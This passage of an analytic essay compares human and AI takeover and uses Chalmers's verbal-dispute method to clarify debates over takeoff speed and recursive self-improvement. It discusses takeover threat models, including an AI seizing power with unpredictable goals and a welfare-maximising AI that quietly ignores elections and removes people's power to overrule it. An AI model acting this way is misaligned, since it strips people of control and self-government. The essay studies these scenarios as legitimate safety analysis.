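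Another reply was that a human takeover is less likely to cause extinction. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unpredictable goals might cause extinction as a side effect. A bad human regime would at least leave survivors who could one day change it. Someone answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a dictator who could replace everybody with AI would not need anyone. Others expected human rulers to be limited by sleep, death and a wish for affection, but AI could help a dictator overcome at least the first two.

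The disagreement about training seems the most important, and neither side has observed how an AI behaves once it no longer needs anyone's approval. Davidson's conclusion is plausible if good behaviour in training is strong evidence of good goals. If that evidence is weak, an AI that seized power could want almost anything, and the usual preference for a human ruler looks safer.

### Good goals or human power

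Davidson compares human and AI takeover almost entirely by what the winner would do. On that view, rule by an AI and rule by a person are equally good if both pursue the same goals and get the same results. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues similarly against Kulveit and colleagues, saying that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to an AI with good goals could be a grave mistake.

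One reason to still care who holds power is that goals can turn out to be wrong. If people in 1700 had locked in their best idea of a good society, they would have locked in much that we now reject. People who keep the power to change course can correct such mistakes, whereas an AI that perfectly pursues fixed goals would preserve the errors in them. This argument supports a system that many people can revise, but it gives little support to a human dictator, who can be as hard to correct as such an AI.

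People may also value having a say for its own sake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could still take away people's ability to overrule it, because losing that ability counts for so little under that goal. It compares this with Tocqueville's description of a mild, provident power that keeps its subjects in "perpetual childhood". Suppose an AI gives everyone excellent health care and interesting work but quietly ignores elections. People who care about self-government would have lost something important, even if those who care only about welfare had no complaint.

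Human power is not always worth preserving either. Bales says that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it. For most people, then, whether a ruler is human or AI probably matters less than whether they could remove the ruler, and the ruler's goals matter most when nobody can.

### Merging with AI

Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has long argued that people need a kind of symbiosis with AI to avoid being left behind. This would address the cause of gradual disempowerment, which is that people become less useful than AI. If people became as capable as AI, companies and governments would have no reason to replace them. A ruler who could think as fast as his AI systems could also understand their plans, so he would keep directing them instead of gradually coming to approve whatever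 they proposed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which AI delegates represent people's interests faithfully and are fast enough to keep up with the competition.

However, the merged person would also face competition. Suppose her AI part needs one minute to reach a decision and her biological brain needs another ten to consider it. A rival who skips the ten minutes can make eleven decisions in the time she takes to make one. She can keep up only if the extra thinking improves her decisions enough to make up for the delay, and in chess the human partner stopped being worth the wait within about twenty years. She might not even notice if she gradually came to accept whatever her AI part concluded. She would then be in the same position as the ruler who only signs, although the identity criterion could still count every decision as hers.

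Even before anyone merges in this way, Sharma and colleagues expect unaided people to lose work to teams of people and AI. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects their members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while people still do part of it.

A defender of merging could reply that technology might one day gradually replace the slow part, the brain, with something faster that works the same way. That would remove the delay but not the competition. Kulveit and colleagues cite Robin Hanson's 2016 description of an economy of uploaded human minds, most of them short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Such a world might count as human, but very few of the people alive today would have any part in running it.

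Governments could instead forbid companies from removing the human part. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the temptation to evade such a rule grows with its cost, and that countries that accept the cost may fall behind those that don't. An international agreement would help, if countries could enforce it. The pressure to remove the human part would also disappear if one merged person or group had no rivals left, but then merging would have kept only that person or group in charge. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* imagines Musk as an emperor who rules through Neuralink and Grok, his company's AI model, and wonders whether the merged Musk would want something good, bad or simply alien.

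## Whether disagreements about takeoff are verbal

Two historians could agree about everything a ruler and his AI did and still disagree about whether a human had taken over. Their dispute would be verbal, meaning that it would disappear once both sides stopped using the contested word and said what they meant. Some arguments about takeoff may also be verbal, but it is hard to tell by listening to them, because people often don't notice when they are using a word differently.

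### Forbidding the contested word

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts with a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Choosing one of these meanings settles the argument.

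Chalmers proposes a test called the method of elimination:

1. Forbid the contested word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of their original argument.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably is.

A sentence is part of the original argument if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question. If people arguing about whether a man is a murderer stop using the word "murderer", they may still disagree about whether he used a knife, whereas people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about everything else about Pluto. Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that nobody can restate the issue without them, such as the only moral word in a language. He also notes that the result applies to the particular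 people arguing, because the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair and a factual dispute between another.

Suppose two observers disagree about whether the laboratory with 100 researchers and several thousand agents has AI that "improves itself". When they describe the laboratory without using that phrase, they agree that the agents do most of the work and that the researchers choose the questions. If they also agree on how much the laboratory would produce without its researchers, their dispute is probably verbal. If one expects 90 per cent of the present output and the other expects 10 per cent, they disagree about a fact, and running the laboratory without its researchers for a few months could settle it.

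### What "takeoff" measures

People also use the word "takeoff" to mean different things. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Matthew Barnett collected the definitions in use because he had often found that people arguing for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff meant something different from what he had assumed.

Imagine that companies build human-level AI in January 2030 and AI far beyond human level in July 2031. World output doubles over the four years before 2030, and doubles again during 2031. Three companies stay within a few months of each other throughout, and AI improves about as fast as earlier trends suggested. The definitions classify this one history in different ways:

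| Definition | What it asks | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | How long is it from human-level AI to superintelligence? | Moderate |
| Christiano | Does world output double in four years before it first doubles in one? | Slow |
| Yudkowsky's "foom" | Does one AI quickly outgrow everyone else? | No |
| Barnett's "continuous takeoff" | Does AI develop roughly as past progress suggested? | Yes |
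| Kovarik | How much useful work can people do during the transition? | Depends on what counts as human work |

*Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's categories of takeoff as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). He cares about clock time because it limits what people can do before superintelligence arrives. In *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Kovarik (2019) proposes measuring this more directly, by how much AI safety work humanity can do in that period.

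At today's pace, 1,000 safety researchers would do 1,500 researcher-years of work in the example's 18 months. If AI made each of them 100 times as effective, they would do 150,000 researcher-years, which would take them 150 years at today's pace. In Kovarik's most extreme case, companies build human-level AI by simulating people who keep their human values. The transition to superintelligence might then take only a few days and still be fully under control.

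This measure requires a decision about which work is human. If AI agents do nearly all the extra safety research, people might get credit for little more than 18 months of work under the contribution criterion. Under the control criterion, they could get credit for the whole 150 years if they can tell good research from bad. If they approve the research without reading it, they gain very little time under either criterion. Whether the simulated people's work counts depends on whether they are still the people they were copied from, or at least human.

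Control seems the best criterion for Kovarik's purpose, which is to measure how far people can influence the outcome. Without it, flawed safety research by an AI with its own goals would count as extra time for humanity. One reader argued in the comments that it would be better to seek more clock time, because people's output can change enormously in a crisis, as it did in the Second World War, and nobody knows how much work safe AI requires. Nobody knows how many months would be enough either, but everyone can agree on how to measure clock time.

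### Hanson and Yudkowsky: one project or many

Yudkowsky argued that one project's AI could improve itself until it surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson expected many projects to advance together, because they trade and copy each other's ideas. As part of this argument, he pointed out that tools have always helped to make better tools.

Hanson suggested in 2008 that the world economy might one day double in between a week and a month. Someone could therefore side with Hanson and expect faster change than most people who believe in an intelligence explosion, so this dispute is not about speed.

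The claim that there will be a local intelligence explosion, or "foom", might be restated without those words as "A project that does less than a tenth of the world's AI research will do more than everyone else combined within two years." Yudkowsky would consider something like this quite possible and Hanson very unlikely, so their dispute is mostly factual. A small part is still verbal, because a company that rents its chips from a competitor isn't entirely separate from the rest of the world, which makes it less clear what counts as a "project".

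Google's recent progress is some evidence for Hanson's view. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that Gemini was finished and no longer counted DeepMind as a frontier laboratory. By late November, four new Gemini models had brought Google back to the front. If leads already grew by themselves, Google should have found it harder to catch up in three months. However, Yudkowsky's argument concerns AI that does most of the inventing, and companies may have stronger models they haven't released. The evidence would be more convincing if rivals could still catch up after AI had taken over most of the research.

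### Christiano and Yudkowsky: slow and fast

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

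Christiano expected companies to build somewhat worse versions of any very powerful AI first, and he expected those versions to transform the economy. Yudkowsky thought AI might have only modest economic effects until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful. For a given date of superintelligence, Christiano's view implies more change beforehand, though people who hear that he expects a "slow takeoff" may imagine that the world will change later than Yudkowsky expects.

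Even without the words "slow", "fast" and "takeoff", they would still disagree about whether the four-year doubling will come first. That is a factual dispute, and it doesn't depend on where we draw the boundary between people and AI, because world output includes what both produce. If Yudkowsky is right, the decisive evidence may arrive too late to use.

Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore looked for an earlier test. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this question. The result is much weaker evidence about takeoff, because AI could become good at mathematics surprisingly early and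 still transform the economy over four years.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to take decades because people and organisations adopt technology slowly, and they expect people to remain in control. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

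The word "normal" makes the views sound further apart than they are. Electricity was a normal technology in this sense, and it changed almost everything about how people live. In a joint article in November 2025, members of both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can do. They also agreed that AI with such abilities would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon.

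*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) describes a similar split over the use of AI in research. Some observers take it as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools. These views are compatible if the extension is mundane this year but leads to full automation in three years.

Removing the contested words still leaves at least two factual questions. One is whether AI will soon do AI research without people and make it much faster. The other is how quickly hospitals, banks and factories would then change. A reader can agree with *AI 2027* on the first question and with Narayanan and Kapoor on the second.

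Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Testing this requires deciding which tools count as simple. If the forecasters may consult a language model, the contest is between AI and a human-AI hybrid, and a draw would show very little about unaided people.

The two groups may also have different values. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient and are wary of restricting AI on the assumption that superintelligence is coming. Two people who both put the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent could still disagree about restrictions if one cared more about avoiding it and the other cared more about keeping AI widely available.

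### Google DeepMind: no speed-up and a major factor

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) listed "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as a finding. In November, according to The News International, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in recent gains.

These statements can both be true because an acceleration is a change in speed. If AI had been responsible for a third of DeepMind's progress every year for three years, it would have been a major factor throughout without causing any acceleration over that period. DeepMind's data also allowed for a real speed-up that the company could not yet distinguish from chance.

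Google's staff use "recursive self-improvement" broadly. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* describes a September interview with Logan Kilpatrick of DeepMind, in which the term covered AI that helps researchers write code, design experiments and evaluate results. One example is AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based agent that sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which shortened the whole training process by about 1 per cent. That would save about 20 hours in a 12-week run. This is a clear case of AI helping to build its successor, but halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1 per cent.

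Newspaper paraphrases may have exaggerated the contrast. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, writes that self-improvement is driving the recent leap. Xataka points out that Kavukcuoglu did not credit self-improvement alone and attributed much of the gain to investments and decisions from six or seven months earlier. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview did not quantify the effect.

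If we avoid the words "self-improvement" and "acceleration", the question becomes how much worse or later the Gemini 4 models would have been without AI's help. DeepMind and its chief, Kavukcuoglu, could still disagree about that. The evidence in the October report came largely from a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, and most of the Gemini 4 models came out later, so Kavukcuoglu may have had newer evidence. Or he may have been more optimistic while investors were worrying about Alphabet's planned spending of about $205 billion.

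More data may not settle the question, because DeepMind attributed Argon's high score to investment and computing power, and AI systems also run on computing power. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* quotes Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement and thinks the process speeds up when a team that used to ask for chips asks for a quota of Argon's time instead. If the team then makes a discovery, one person can credit the chips and another the AI that ran on them. DeepMind could learn more by giving similar teams equal computing power and letting only some of them use AI agents.

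The term caused another apparent disagreement in October. IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声* reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was beginning recursive self-improvement. In the same week, Gladstone AI reported that most of the researchers it had interviewed at leading laboratories thought recursive self-improvement might begin within 3 to 12 months. Brin seems to have meant a process in which people and models work together. If the researchers meant one that runs without people, they and Brin could agree about what was happening at Google.

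### Erdil and Kokotajlo: full automation in 2040

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In Patel's summary, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040. The 13-year gap is hard to interpret because Patel doesn't define full automation there. Kokotajlo said in the interview that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. If Erdil's date refers to all human work, including plumbing and childcare, AI research could be automated well before then.

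It is also unclear how much Erdil has changed his mind. An earlier interview by Patel has a section called "AGI will take another 3 decades". If artificial general intelligence and full automation mean the same thing, he now expects it much sooner. Patel separates the two stages in his own forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

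Erdil restated the dispute in a way that would satisfy Chalmers. Suppose the supply of chips stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed. The question is whether better AI would use them so much more efficiently that the feedback would continue through many factors of ten, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 per cent.

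This is a factual disagreement, though a smaller one than the dates suggest. Moving from a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) to a 50 per cent chance (even odds) takes evidence that is four times as likely if the feedback is coming as if it isn't. Both men also thought the difference wasn't huge, and that civilisation needs a plan in either case. Erdil named Christiano as another person who believes in this feedback more than Erdil does. Christiano once argued that takeoff would be "slow", so the old label is a poor guide to who expects superintelligence soon.

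Better measurements of how much software progress speeds up further software progress could help settle the disagreement. If each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes less time than the last, even after allowing for new chips, Erdil should become more confident that this feedback is real. Kokotajlo should become less confident of it if AI takes over nearly all the research and the doubling times still don't get shorter.

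Forbidding a word also cleared up a misunderstanding about the outcome. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless companies slow down substantially. He and Erdil also disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, and how much we can learn about that from the good behaviour of current AI. This disagreement is also factual, although it is about what AI systems will value.

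### When a definition has consequences

Forbidding a word can make a dispute look pointless even when something important depends on how the word is defined. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that people can mean different things by a word and still really disagree, because each is urging the other to use the word in a certain way. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation. They discuss a missionary who calls gentle people "good" and islanders who call fierce warriors "good". The philosopher R. M. Hare reasoned that since the two sides really disagree, they must mean the same thing by the word, an inference Plunkett and Sundell reject.

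The bills against self-improving AI would give some verbal disputes practical consequences. If a law banned AI that improves itself "without human input", a prosecutor and a company might agree about everything that happened and disagree only about whether a manager who signed off without reading provided input. By Chalmers's test, their dispute is probably wholly verbal, but a fine or a prison sentence could depend on it. Credit can also depend on words, as when mathematicians agree on what an AI contributed to a proof but not on whether it was an author.

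Chalmers accepts this. He distinguishes "mere" verbal disputes, where nothing important depends on the word, from disputes over laws, contracts and words such as "torture", where the choice of definition affects people's lives. The distinction matters because, as Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. That would be the wrong response for the prosecutor, because the choice of definition matters in that case.

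Even here, the test helps people see what they disagree about. If legislators avoid the phrase "human input", they can ask whether a company should be allowed to train AI that nobody has examined. They may still disagree, because some care more about safety and others about cheaper medicine or keeping up with China. When they write the law, they can choose a phrase that does what they want, but the judge who later applies the law has to interpret the phrase they chose.

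However, agreeing on what a word means may not settle a conflict of values. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two senators could disagree about banning "recursive self-improvement" even after adopting the same definition, or without ever having used the term differently.

People may also argue about which question deserves attention. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on whether an explosion is near. This isn't a dispute about what "explosion" means. Someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks needs to know what models can do this year, whether or not progress is accelerating.

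A definition usually matters to a forecaster only if people act on it. A court ruling that a laboratory's AI "improves itself" could force the laboratory to stop, which would delay the next model. A forecaster can predict that delay without deciding whether the court used the phrase correctly.

| Dispute | Verbal part | What remains | What would settle the factual part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky | Small: what belongs to a "project" | Factual: whether one project can outgrow all the others | Whether the leader's advantage keeps growing once AI does most of the research |
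| Christiano and Yudkowsky | The labels "slow" and "fast" | Factual: how much the economy changes before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful | Whether world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one |
| *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* | The word "normal" | Factual: how fast research and adoption will go. Values: how to weigh a possible disaster against the costs of restrictions | Whether research speeds up sharply without people, and how long other industries take to change |
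| DeepMind's report and Kavukcuoglu | Most of it: "acceleration" and "self-improvement" | Factual: how much AI helped | Comparing similar teams with and without AI agents, given equal computing power |
| Erdil and Kokotajlo | What "full automation" covers | Factual: how far better software can speed up its own improvement | Whether doublings in software efficiency keep getting shorter after allowing for new chips |
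| Whether an unread signature is "human input" | All of it, with legal consequences | Values: what companies should be allowed to do | Nothing, if both sides already agree on what happened |
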